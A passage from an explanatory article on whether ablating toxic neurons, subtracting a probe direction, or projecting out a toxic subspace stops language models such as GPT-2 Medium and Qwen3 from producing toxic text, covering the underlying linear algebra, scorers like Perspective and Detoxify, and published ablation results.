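# Does removing toxic neurons or vectors from a language model stop toxic output?

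## How toxic text arises in a language model, and three ways to remove it

Toxic output usually means insults, slurs, threats and obscenity in the text that a language model generates. Models learn to produce it from the web pages in their training data, and researchers have traced part of it to specific neurons, small units inside the network whose output makes such words more likely. Switching those neurons off works poorly, because the model still produces slurs. In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) switched off the 500 most toxic neurons in each of two small models, OpenAI's GPT-2 Medium and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3.

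### The feed-forward layer as a sum of vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it maintains a running vector, the residual stream, which in GPT-2 Medium is a list of 1,024 numbers. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and each adds to the stream twice. First, attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward layer, or MLP, computes an output from each token's vector separately and adds that too. Because the layers only add to the stream, the final vector is the sum of everything that came before. The model takes the dot product of this vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities for the next token.

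The output of a feed-forward layer is itself a sum, as Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, pointed out:

FFN(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Here x is the incoming residual stream, and each term belongs to one neuron. Training fixes the neuron's key kᵢ and value vector vᵢ. The dot product kᵢ · x measures how well the stream matches the key, and a simple function f turns it into the activation mᵢ, a single number. A neuron can therefore only add a multiple of its own value vector to the stream. GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons in each layer, which makes 98,304 value vectors in all. The formula is exact except that it omits a constant term.

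The sign of the activation will matter a good deal. GPT-2's f is a function called GELU, which passes large positive inputs through almost unchanged and turns negative inputs into small negative numbers, never lower than about −0.17. A GPT-2 neuron that looks inactive may still be adding a sliver of its value vector backwards. Newer models mostly use gated layers, in which each neuron has two reading vectors, gᵢ and uᵢ, in place of one key:

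mᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

SiLU has much the same shape as GELU, but its output is multiplied by a second factor that can be any size, positive or negative, so a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation. Llama and OLMo use this form and Gemma uses a similar one, according to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025). Gating changes how the weights are computed, but the layer's output is still a weighted sum of fixed value vectors.

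Geva and colleagues translated value vectors, each a list of 1,024 numbers, into words that people can read. They took the dot product of a value vector v with the stored vector e of every token in the vocabulary. Adding mv to the stream multiplies a token's weight, meaning its probability before the model rescales all probabilities to sum to one, by exp(m × e · v). The static score e · v is the same for every input, while the activation m changes from one input to the next. If a token's static score is 0.5, an activation of 4 multiplies its weight by about 7.4, and an activation of −4 divides it by the same amount. Sorting the vocabulary by static score shows which words the neuron promotes. For one value vector in GPT-2, the top words are "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers"; for another, they are "which, whose, whom".

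Not every list is so clear. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns in the top 30 tokens for each of 120 value vectors from a small GPT-2. About 37% of the tokens fitted a recognisable concept, against 16% for random vectors. The projection therefore does better than chance but leaves most tokens unexplained. Geva and colleagues also acknowledge that value vectors may combine into meanings that none of them has alone, which inspecting single neurons cannot rule out.

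### Finding the toxic neurons

There are too many word lists (98,304) to read carefully, so Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, narrowed the search with a toxicity probe, a linear classifier that takes the model's internal state as input instead of the text. They ran GPT-2 Medium on comments from a public data set of 561,808, each labeled toxic or non-toxic. The data set came from a competition run by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. For each comment, they averaged the last layer's residual stream over all tokens and trained the probe to predict the label from that average. The probe correctly classified 94% of the comments in the tenth they had held out.

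What makes the probe useful here is its weight vector, w. It also has 1,024 entries, so it lies in the same space as the value vectors and can serve as a toxic direction. Lee and colleagues ranked every value vector v by its cosine similarity to w, that is, by

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. They kept the top 128, roughly one in 770, as the toxic vectors. Projected onto the vocabulary, some of these read as follows (with the swear words censored):

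| Neuron in GPT-2 Medium | Tokens it promotes most |
|---|---|
| Layer 19, no. 770 | sh\*t, a\*\*, cr\*p, f\*ck, garbage, trash |
| Layer 12, no. 771 | delusional, hypocritical, arrogant, nonsense |
| Layer 18, no. 2669 | degener, whining, idiots, stupid, smug |
| Layer 16, no. 255 | disgrace, shameful, coward, unacceptable |

One neuron evidently promotes swearing, while others promote contempt or moral condemnation. Words such as "nonsense" and "unacceptable" also have many inoffensive uses.

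The cut-off at 128 is a matter of convenience. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a study of direct preference optimisation (DPO, a way of fine-tuning a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts), Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) trained probes in the same way on four models, all with accuracy above 91%, and took the top 256 value vectors from each model. They also tried a stricter rule, which required at least one toxic word among a vector's ten top tokens, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which words were toxic. By that rule GPT-2 Medium had 59 toxic neurons, Mistral-7B had 14, Llama-3.1-8B had 7 and Gemma-2-2B had 3. Yet the four models' toxicity scores on the same prompts were all between 0.49 and 0.55, so Gemma's three neurons are unlikely to account for its score.

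The probe's high accuracy shows that the final residual stream contains enough information to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, but not that the model relies on the direction w when it generates a slur. Lee and colleagues tested whether it does by subtracting w from the stream during generation, which made the output less toxic.

Vectors at the bottom of the ranking can also promote toxic text. Duan and colleagues give the example of neuron 2198 in layer 22 of Qwen3, whose value vector points away from the probe. The neuron promotes tokens such as "heed" and "stable" when its activation is positive, but swear words when it is negative. A search for toxic vectors misses anti-toxic vectors like this one, although their activations can turn negative in a gated model.

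### Ablation, subtraction and projection

Researchers have tried to remove toxicity from a model's internals in three main ways, and the word "removal" covers quite different operations.

Ablation sets the activation mᵢ of each chosen neuron to zero and leaves the other neurons unchanged, so the term mᵢvᵢ drops out of the sum. A milder version multiplies the activation by a factor below one.

Subtraction acts on the residual stream while the model is running. Lee and colleagues replaced the last layer's stream x with x − αw at each step, where w is the probe's vector and α is a number they chose by trial. They also tried replacing w with a single toxic value vector, or with a direction that summarises many of them. The amount subtracted is the same whether or not the stream contains anything toxic.

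Projection acts on the weights. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, introduced an edit of this kind under the name ProFS. If the columns of a matrix V are the value vectors of one layer, the edit is

V_edited = (I − P) V, with P = t₁t₁ᵀ + … + tₖtₖᵀ

where I is the identity matrix and t₁ to tₖ are perpendicular vectors of length one. Together these vectors span a toxic subspace, the set of all their combinations. Multiplying by I − P deletes from every value vector, toxic or not, whatever part of it lies in the subspace. The experimenter does this once, and the model then runs like any other.

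To find the directions t, Uppaal and colleagues ran matched pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and took the difference between the two internal vectors for each pair. They first removed the average direction of the non-toxic sentences, which corresponds to commas and words like "the" that the model needs. They then used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of what was left. With 500 pairs on GPT-2, the first direction corresponds to swear words and slurs, and the second to "damn, really, kinda, stupid". But the third corresponds to "disclaimer, Opinion, Statement" and the fourth to "nation, globalization, continent". The choice of k therefore needs care, because removing a few directions too many also removes ordinary topics from the model.

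A toy case shows how the three operations differ. Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, where the first represents a push towards slurs and the second represents everything else, and a layer has three neurons with value vectors v₁ = (4, 1), v₂ = (1, 3) and v₃ = (−1, 2). The toxic direction is (1, 0). Its cosines with v₁, v₂ and v₃ are 0.97, 0.32 and −0.45, so any search would flag v₁ and pass over the other two. A hostile prompt produces the activations 1, 2 and −1, so the layer adds (4, 1) + (2, 6) + (1, −2) = (7, 5). A harmless prompt produces the activations 0, 1 and 1, so the layer adds (0, 5).

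| Edit | Layer's effect, hostile prompt | Layer's effect, harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 5) | (0, 5) |
| Ablation of v₁ | (3, 4) | (0, 5) |
| Subtraction of 5 × (1, 0) | (2, 5) | (−5, 5) |
| Projection of all three value vectors | (0, 5) | (0, 5) |

Ablation leaves a component of 3 towards slurs, because v₂ adds a little in the toxic direction and v₃, whose activation is negative, adds some too. It also removes the harmless part of v₁. Subtraction removes a fixed 5, which is too little for the hostile prompt and far too much for the harmless one. Projection sets the first coordinate of every value vector to zero, so no set of activations can restore it.

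The example makes projection look better than it is, because it assumes that the toxic direction is known exactly and that the model needs it for nothing else. Projection also changes only what the edited layers write to the stream. If an attention head has already added a push of 2 towards slurs, the edited layer doesn't remove it, whereas subtraction in the last layer acts on the total, whatever its source.

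### Prompts, scorers and perplexity

To test an edit, researchers give the model sentence beginnings that tend to draw out abuse, and score what it writes next. These prompts usually come from *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* (2020), for which Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit, a quarter from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut each sentence in half to make a prompt and a continuation. They ran five models on the prompts, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, and found 1,225 "challenge" prompts that had drawn at least one extremely toxic output (a score of 0.9) from every model. Later researchers studying toxic neurons use 1,199 of these. Many of the challenge prompts are toxic themselves, while others look innocent but break off in the middle of a set phrase, as in "So I'm starting to think she's full of". Scores on these prompts measure how a model behaves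 when provoked, so they are a poor guide to how often it swears in ordinary use.

An automatic classifier then scores the opening of each continuation, which is the first 20 tokens in Geva and colleagues' experiments and the first 10 in Duan and colleagues'. One such classifier is Perspective API, a free web service from Jigsaw that returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely a text is to be toxic. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough to drive others out of a conversation. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves and agreed with Perspective on 80, so the score for any single prompt is unreliable, though averages over a thousand prompts are decent.

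The other common scorer is Detoxify, an open-source classifier that researchers can run on their own machines. The model page, Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta*, lists the Jigsaw comment competitions as its training data. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observe in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Detoxify therefore inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It counts profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent, and it can miss more indirect hostility. In the neuron experiments, the probe that selects the toxic neurons was also trained on Jigsaw's comments, so selection and scoring use much the same notion of toxicity, which should favour the edit. A mismatch of definitions is therefore unlikely to explain why silencing 500 neurons changes the Detoxify score by less than 0.1.

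A low toxicity score is easy to get by wrecking the model, because gibberish contains few insults. Hence the second measurement, perplexity, which tests how well the model still predicts ordinary text, usually Wikipedia articles from a collection called WikiText. For a text of t tokens it is

PPL = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token as it came. GPT-2 Medium's perplexity is 21.7, which means that on average it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about 22 equally likely tokens. Toxicity and perplexity pull against each other. Yang and colleagues found that subtracting more of the probe direction kept lowering toxicity and kept raising perplexity. A fair comparison of two edits therefore holds the damage constant, as Lee and colleagues did when they chose α so that perplexity matched that of a DPO-trained model. Even so,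 encyclopaedia articles are a narrow sample of language, and an edit could harm a model's handling of, say, angry dialogue in a novel without much effect on this number.

Toxicity scores from different papers are not comparable, even where the set-ups look identical. Lee and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both ran an unmodified GPT-2 Medium on the 1,199 challenge prompts, and their perplexities agree to within rounding. But Lee and colleagues report a toxicity score of 0.453, measured with Perspective, while Yang and colleagues report 0.545, measured with Detoxify. That gap is larger than the effect of silencing 500 neurons. Geva and colleagues report a different quantity, the share of continuations that score above 0.5, which was 58.5% for GPT-2.

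Toxicity scores from different papers may not be comparable even if both used Perspective, because Jigsaw retrained it over the years, often without notice. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same RealToxicityPrompts data in February 2023 and found that the number of prompts counted as toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the stored outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, and 24 places in its ranking shifted. They recommended rescoring old outputs before comparing anything with them. That will soon be impossible with Perspective, which goes out of service after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million existing snippets of text, but the archive can't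 be used to score the output of a newly edited model. After that, a figure such as the 0.453 for GPT-2 Medium can be compared only with other figures from the same experiment.

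## Why a toxic direction can be rebuilt from the vectors that remain

According to Duan and colleagues, silencing 500 toxic neurons achieves so little because a feed-forward layer outputs a weighted sum of its value vectors, and many different weighted sums give the same result. After the toxic vectors are deleted, the remaining ones can still add up to a vector that promotes slurs, even if none of them looks toxic alone. They conclude that an edit has to remove the whole toxic subspace. The paper came out in January 2026 and was published that July in the proceedings of ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference.

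### Two routes back to a deleted direction

Suppose the residual stream has only three coordinates and the toxic direction is t = (1, 0, 0). The second coordinate stands for sport, say, and the third for weather. One layer has five neurons:

| Value vector | Cosine with t |
|---|---|
| v₁ = (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.99 |
| v₂ = (0.2, 0.98, 0) | 0.20 |
| v₃ = (0.2, −0.98, 0) | 0.20 |
| v₄ = (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.60 |
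| v₅ = (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

A search for toxic vectors flags v₁ and nothing else, so the experimenter deletes v₁. Of the four that remain, v₂ mostly promotes sport and v₃ mostly suppresses it. But if an input gives both of them an activation of 2, the layer adds

2v₂ + 2v₃ = (0.4, 1.96, 0) + (0.4, −1.96, 0) = (0.8, 0, 0)

The sport components cancel and the two small toxic components add up. The result is nearly as strong as v₁ at an activation of 1, and purer, because v₁ also had a small sport component.

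Another route goes through the anti-toxic vector v₄, which pushes towards slurs when its activation is negative:

−1v₄ + 0.8v₅ = (0.6, 0, −0.8) + (0, 0, 0.8) = (0.6, 0, 0)

Here v₅ has no toxic component, but it helps rebuild the toxic direction by cancelling the weather component of v₄. Ranking vectors one at a time can't reveal this, because v₅ appears harmless in any test of v₅ alone.

Projection blocks both routes. It replaces every value vector v with (I − ttᵀ)v, which in this example means setting the first coordinate to zero. Then v₂ becomes (0, 0.98, 0), v₃ becomes (0, −0.98, 0), v₄ becomes (0, 0, 0.8) and v₅ stays as it is. With the same activations as before, each route now yields (0, 0, 0). No other choice of activations does better, because

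Σ mᵢ(I − ttᵀ)vᵢ = (I − ttᵀ) Σ mᵢvᵢ

whatever the numbers mᵢ are. Projecting the vectors one by one has the same effect as projecting their sum. The protection still covers only what the edited layer writes, and real toxic content may need more directions than one.

### How many neurons would have to go

The toy layer has five vectors in three dimensions, so it has some to spare. GPT-2 Medium has far more to spare, with 4,096 value vectors per layer in 1,024 dimensions. It takes at least 1,024 vectors to span that space, meaning that their combinations reach every point in it. How many vectors can be deleted before some directions can't be rebuilt depends on how the vectors are arranged. If thousands of them lay in one plane, deleting a few of the others could make some directions impossible to rebuild.

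In the favourable case, the vectors are in general position, meaning that every set of 1,024 spans the space. Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon note in *Full Spark Frames* (2011) that any N − M of N such vectors in M dimensions can then be removed and the rest will still span the space. One layer of GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 vectors in 1,024 dimensions, so an experimenter would have to delete at least 3,073 neurons, just over three quarters of the layer, before the rest failed to span the space. All 24 layers write to the same residual stream, so the threshold for the whole model is 97,281 of 98,304 neurons. Deleting 500 neurons is far below both thresholds.

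Combinations of the remaining vectors can still approximate the toxic direction t when fewer than 1,024 vectors are left. If k vectors with random directions remain, their combinations can reproduce on average k/1,024 of the squared length of t. The best combination has a cosine of about 0.9995 with t when 1,023 vectors remain, and about 0.71 when 512 remain.

It is hard to say whether trained value vectors are in general position. Vectors with random continuous entries are in general position with probability one, but training doesn't draw vectors at random. Alexeev and colleagues also proved that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no efficient method can check the property for an arbitrary collection. Looser measurements give mixed results. *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the weight matrices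 of feed-forward layers have full rank numerically, so their vectors span the space, but that their effective rank is lower, which means they cover some directions more strongly than others. *Metis* (2025), a study of low-precision training, found that a few singular values carry most of the energy of the feed-forward output weights in a large model of the GPT-2 type. Singular values measure how strong a matrix's output can be along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

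Some directions can therefore be rebuilt only in theory. For example, the vectors (0.01, 1) and (0.01, −1) span the plane, but building (1, 0) from them requires an activation of 50 on each. Alexeev and colleagues raise the same concern about their own subject, noting that a set of vectors can span a space and still be badly conditioned.

A more basic objection to the count is that it applies to every direction in the space, including the one that promotes "tea", the one that promotes French, and any direction chosen at random. So it can't explain why toxicity in particular should survive a deletion. The unedited model's vectors also span the toxic direction in every layer, yet the model doesn't swear on most prompts. The reconstruction argument requires spanning, but spanning establishes very little, because it assumes that the activations can be chosen freely.

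The model's 4,096 activations cannot vary independently, because it computes each one from the incoming residual stream x through a fixed key, and x has only 1,024 entries. In the toy layer, the first route needs v₂ and v₃ to be active together. If training has left them with opposite keys, k₃ = −k₂, then any input that activates v₂ strongly turns v₃ off. The two vectors still span the same plane, but the model never uses that route.

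### What the activation function permits

The activation function also limits the sign and size of each value vector's weight. ReLU, for example, replaces negative inputs with zero, so a ReLU layer can only add its value vectors, never subtract them. This rules out the reconstruction that uses v₄ and makes spanning the space harder. If the vectors point in random directions, Wendel's theorem in geometric probability implies that about 2,048 must remain, twice the number of dimensions, before sums with positive weights are likely to reach every direction. A full layer of 4,096 is still well above that number.

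GELU's minimum value is about −0.17, and *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) gives −0.2785 for SiLU. According to *GELU Activation Function in Deep Learning* (2023), GELU reaches its minimum at an input of about −0.75 and rises back towards zero as the input becomes more negative. A neuron whose key strongly mismatches the input therefore adds almost nothing. The table shows how far v₄ alone could push towards t in each case.

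| Type of neuron | Lowest activation | Largest push from v₄ towards t |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 |
| GELU | −0.17 | 0.10 |
| SiLU without a gate | −0.28 | 0.17 |
| SiLU with a gate | no fixed limit | no fixed limit |

With GELU it would take six neurons like v₄, all at their minimum, to supply the 0.6 that a single gated neuron could. That may not be much of an obstacle in a model with so many neurons. Suppose that the 4,096 value vectors of a layer all have length one and cover the space evenly, an arrangement called a tight frame. Then

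t = ¼ Σ (t · vᵢ) vᵢ

where ¼ is 1,024 divided by 4,096. The typical size of t · vᵢ is 1/32, so the typical activation needed is about 0.008, a twentieth of what GELU allows on the negative side. The floor at −0.17 stops any single neuron from pushing hard backwards. It does not stop thousands of them from doing so together, provided that their signs are right.

Small negative activations are normal in GPT-2 Medium. Yang and colleagues found that 87% of its neurons have a negative activation on average, compared with about 50% in the three gated models they studied. The 87% includes most of the 100 neurons whose value vectors are closest to the toxicity probe, averaged over the challenge prompts and 20 generated tokens for each. Setting such a neuron's negative activation to zero removes a slight push away from slurs, which is the opposite of what the experimenter wants. The averages may hide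 brief bursts of positive activation when the model picks a swear word, so zeroing the neuron could still either raise or lower toxicity in the actual output. But these negative activations are one reason why a vector's rank by closeness to the probe is a poor guide to what deleting it will do.

In a gated layer the limits mostly don't apply, because the second factor in the activation, u · x, can be strongly negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* points out that reversing the signs of both u and the value vector v leaves the neuron's output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel in the product.

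In a gated model, whether a neuron's value vector points towards the probe or away from it depends on an arbitrary sign set during training. Two models could therefore behave identically on every input and yet have different lists of toxic vectors. A ranking that takes only the highest cosines should miss about half of the neurons most closely aligned with the toxic direction. Ranking by the absolute value of the cosine would include them, but it would not show which of them the model uses to produce slurs.

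Duan and colleagues overrode the activations of neurons to test how much sign and size matter. They first multiplied the positive activations of selected neurons by ten. In Qwen3, toxicity rose quickly when they did this to toxic neurons and fell when they did it to neurons the researchers call non-toxic. They then set the signs of the activations so that the output of the feed-forward layers pointed more towards the probe direction, which kept toxicity high. Reversing the signs brought toxicity close to zero.

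These tests confirm that the sign and size of activations can control toxicity. They are weaker evidence about reconstruction after a deletion, because the experimenters set the activations, while reconstruction depends on which activations the model produces on its own. Duan and colleagues also use "non-toxic" for the vectors with the lowest cosine to the probe, which are anti-toxic vectors like v₄. Their examples show that anti-toxic vectors promote swear words when the activation is negative, but not that neutral vectors like v₂ and v₃ can combine to rebuild a toxic direction.

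### Existing contributions or new combinations

The claim that the remaining vectors combine into toxic content can mean two things. It can mean that many neurons weakly aligned with the toxic direction were already making slurs more likely before the deletion, and still do afterwards. It can also mean that the deletion changes what the remaining neurons do, so that they combine in ways they did not in the intact model.

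A little algebra separates the two. Let s be the feed-forward layers' total push along t for a given token, s = Σ mᵢ(vᵢ · t), and let D be the set of deleted neurons. If mᵢ′ is the activation of a surviving neuron after the deletion, the new total is

s′ = s − Σ mᵢ(vᵢ · t) + Σ (mᵢ′ − mᵢ)(vᵢ · t)

where the first sum runs over the neurons in D and the second over all the others. If toxicity survives because of existing contributions, the first sum is small compared with s. If it survives because of new combinations, the first sum may be large, but the second makes up for it.

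Some invented numbers show how existing contributions could be enough. Suppose 500 toxic neurons contribute 0.3 each and 50,000 weakly aligned ones contribute 0.01 each:

| Group (invented numbers) | Push per neuron | Total push |
|---|---|---|
| 500 toxic neurons | 0.3 | 150 |
| 50,000 weakly aligned neurons | 0.01 | 500 |

Each toxic neuron pushes 30 times as hard as a weak one, so any sensible ranking would put all 500 toxic neurons at the top. Yet deleting them lowers the total push only from 650 to 500, or by 23%. The effect on the text could be even smaller. If the model writes a slur whenever the total exceeds 400, it will still write the slur after the deletion.

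The example depends on all 50,000 weak contributions having the same sign. With random signs they would mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 2 (the square root of 50,000, times 0.01) instead of 500. Most neurons' value vectors almost inevitably have some small component along t, but for the contributions to add up, the activations must also match the signs of those components on the prompts that matter. A neuron's activation must be positive if its value vector points partly towards t, and negative if it points partly away.

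Figures from Geva and colleagues suggest that small contributions can add up in this way, at least for ordinary words. They ran GPT-2 Medium on Wikipedia text and looked at cases where a feed-forward layer moved the token the model eventually chose into first place. The ten neurons with the largest output in that layer each added 1.3 on average to the token's score, while ten neurons picked at random each added 0.01. The top ten therefore added about 13 in total, but if the random ten are typical, the other 4,086 neurons together added about 41.

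That estimate is shaky. The figure of 0.01 is rounded, so the true total could be anywhere between about 20 and 60. More seriously, part of the 0.01 may be a push that raises every token's score equally, which has no effect on the probabilities. The figure also concerns encyclopaedia articles, where few of the chosen tokens would be slurs. For toxicity itself, the best evidence is Yang and colleagues' measurements of preference training, in which most of the change lies outside the toxic neurons.

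For the same input x, deleting a neuron doesn't change the activation mᵢ of any other neuron in its layer, because each neuron computes its activation from x alone. New combinations of the remaining vectors must therefore come from other changes. Later layers receive an altered stream and may respond to it differently. Once the model outputs a different word, its later computations use different text. A new prompt or further training can also produce combinations that the original test never triggered.

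An experiment could test which reading is right by deleting the toxic neurons while holding every other neuron at the activation it has in the intact model on the same text. If the output stays toxic, new combinations of the remaining feed-forward vectors aren't needed to explain it. If the output stops being toxic, and becomes toxic again once the other neurons are allowed to respond, then changes in their activations are restoring the toxicity.

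Duan and colleagues do not separate the two readings, and their wording has shifted between them. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, attributed toxic output to the "cumulative directional bias" of the feed-forward layers, which describes existing contributions. The 2026 version says that removed vectors can be "reconstructed", which sounds more like new combinations. The small drop in toxicity after silencing 500 neurons is consistent with both readings, and also with a third explanation, that much of what makes slurs more likely comes from attention heads and never passes through a value vector.

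If the weak contributions were there all along, a researcher can measure them in the intact model and design an edit that covers them. If the model instead forms new combinations in response to each edit, those measurements will miss them, and an edit that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. Projection has an advantage in both cases because it works for any activations, but it removes only the directions the researcher chose.

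### Why concepts overlap

One reason to expect many weak contributors is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. A space of 1,024 dimensions can hold at most 1,024 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model represents 100,000 concepts, some of their directions must overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the result interference, meaning that reading one concept also picks up any overlapping concepts present in the same text. Likewise, a neuron that adds a vector for one concept also adds a little of every concept whose direction overlaps with that vector.

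Geometry requires only small overlaps between a model's directions. By a standard bound that Alexeev and colleagues quote, among 100,000 directions in 1,024 dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of at least 0.031 in absolute value. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so allowing slight overlap makes room for an enormous number of directions. Crowding alone would therefore give most value vectors only a faint toxic component.

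Related concepts can overlap far more. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where unrelated concepts share dimensions, from structural interference, where concepts share dimensions because they are connected in the data. In its example, a model of simple games represents "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in one subspace and "heads" and "tails" in another, perpendicular one. Slurs presumably overlap structurally with anger, contempt and informal speech. In GPT-2 Medium, the neuron that promotes swearing most strongly also promotes "garbage" and "trash".

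An analysis by Yang and colleagues suggests which kind is more common. They took the 128 value vectors in GPT-2 Medium closest to the probe and extracted three perpendicular directions, corresponding roughly to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. Then they compared every value vector in the model with all three. For 74.7% of the vectors the signs conflicted, meaning that the vector pointed partly towards at least one toxic direction and partly away from another. Yang and colleagues took this as a reason not to sort neurons by a toxic subspace. But if the three signs were random, they would conflict for 75% of vectors. The typical value vector therefore seems to have no particular relation to toxicity, and its small toxic components are probably incidental.

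Incidental components along the toxic direction tend to cancel, as with the random signs above. Structural overlap is more likely to produce contributions that add up, because a hostile passage activates neurons for anger, contempt and slang together, and their vectors may all point partly in the toxic direction. Projecting out that direction would then remove part of each of these vectors too, and the model might write worse dialogue for an angry character who never uses a slur.

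It is still unclear how far superposition holds in large language models, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls it "a hypothesis, not an established fact". The reconstruction argument doesn't depend on superposition, because every layer of GPT-2 Medium has four times as many value vectors as dimensions, however many concepts the model has. Shi and colleagues also point out that a neuron can respond to several concepts even when the concepts' directions are perpendicular, if those directions are rotated relative to the neurons. Toxicity could then have a direction to itself and still depend on thousands of neurons, each supplying a small part of it.

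## Experiments that silence individual neurons

Duan and colleagues tried both silencing and weakening toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium and Qwen3-0.6B-Base. On the 1,199 challenge prompts, they multiplied the activations of the top k neurons by a fixed factor between 0 and 0.8. The drops of 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3 come from the strongest setting, which multiplied the activations of the top 500 neurons by 0.

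### How much the 500 neurons matter

The drops look larger as a share of the starting scores. Yang and colleagues got 0.545 for an unedited GPT-2 Medium with the same scorer and prompts, so a drop of 0.08 is about 15%. Larger Qwen3 models start at 0.45 to 0.47 in Duan and colleagues' tests. If the 0.6B model starts there too, its toxicity fell by 8 or 9%. These are fairly large drops for 500 neurons, which make up half a percent of GPT-2's total. It is unclear how much of the drop is specific to toxic neurons, because Duan and colleagues describe no comparison run with 500 randomly chosen neurons.

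Toxicity rose rapidly when Duan and colleagues multiplied toxic neurons' activations by ten, which is compatible with the weak effect of deleting them. In the invented model from earlier, the toxic neurons supply 150 of a total push of 650, so deleting them removes 150, while multiplying their activations by ten adds 1,350. Amplifying a neuron can therefore show that it is able to cause toxic output, even if deleting it shows that the model normally depends on it very little.

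The near-zero toxicity after the sign reversal is harder to interpret, because reversing so many signs changes most of what the feed-forward layers output. The model may have stopped writing sensible English, which would also give a low toxicity score. The plots for these runs show toxicity but not perplexity, so they can't rule this out.

Duan and colleagues inferred reconstruction from the toxicity score and did not measure what the surviving neurons wrote after the deletion. Toxicity from attention heads, a poor choice of neurons, or compensation by later layers would also explain the small drop. Duan and colleagues cite *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, an earlier version of Yang and colleagues' paper, as consistent with their finding. That paper also used ablation and concluded that damping the most toxic neurons is only part of how preference training reduces toxicity. This supports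 the claim that these neurons play a small part, but it doesn't establish what else is involved.

### Choosing neurons by what they respond to

A larger set of experiments gave more varied results. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons whose response distinguishes toxic from non-toxic text, without using value vectors. They ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences from the Jigsaw data through each model and recorded every neuron's highest value on any token of each sentence, before the activation function. They computed each neuron's AUROC, which is the probability that its value is higher for a randomly chosen toxic sentence than for a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means the neuron separates the two groups perfectly. Suau and colleagues call neurons above 0.5 "experts".

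Their simplest intervention, Det-zero, sets the k strongest experts to zero. They tried many values of k for each model and reported the one with the lowest toxicity among those that raised perplexity on Wikipedia by less than 2. To measure toxicity, they generated 25 continuations for each of 5,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and measured the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation. The table gives that share, with the change in perplexity in brackets. It also includes a gentler method, AurA.

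| Model | Unedited | Det-zero | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 | 0.348 (−0.17) | 0.289 (−0.96) |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 (−0.01) | 0.180 (+0.52) |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 (−0.01) | 0.243 (+0.24) |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 (+0.06) | 0.187 (+0.34) |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 (+0.06) | 0.240 (+0.26) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 (+1.94) | 0.218 (+1.98) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 (+0.54) | 0.173 (+0.72) |

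In the first five models, zeroing cut toxicity by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.1, much as Duan and colleagues would predict. It cut toxicity by a factor of 2.9 in Llama 2 and 3.7 in Mistral. The Llama 2 result is less impressive because zeroing raised perplexity by nearly the maximum allowed and lowered the model's score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, from 49% to 32%. Mistral's score fell from 59% to 53%. So in at least one model, silencing selected units removed most of the measured toxicity with moderate side effects.

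Silencing more units does not reliably improve a weak result. On MPT-7B, zeroing more than about 2,000 experts raised both toxicity and perplexity. When Suau and colleagues zeroed every unit with an AUROC above 0.5, perplexity rose from 6 to over 1,000, so the units that respond to toxic text evidently have other functions too.

### Damping instead of zeroing

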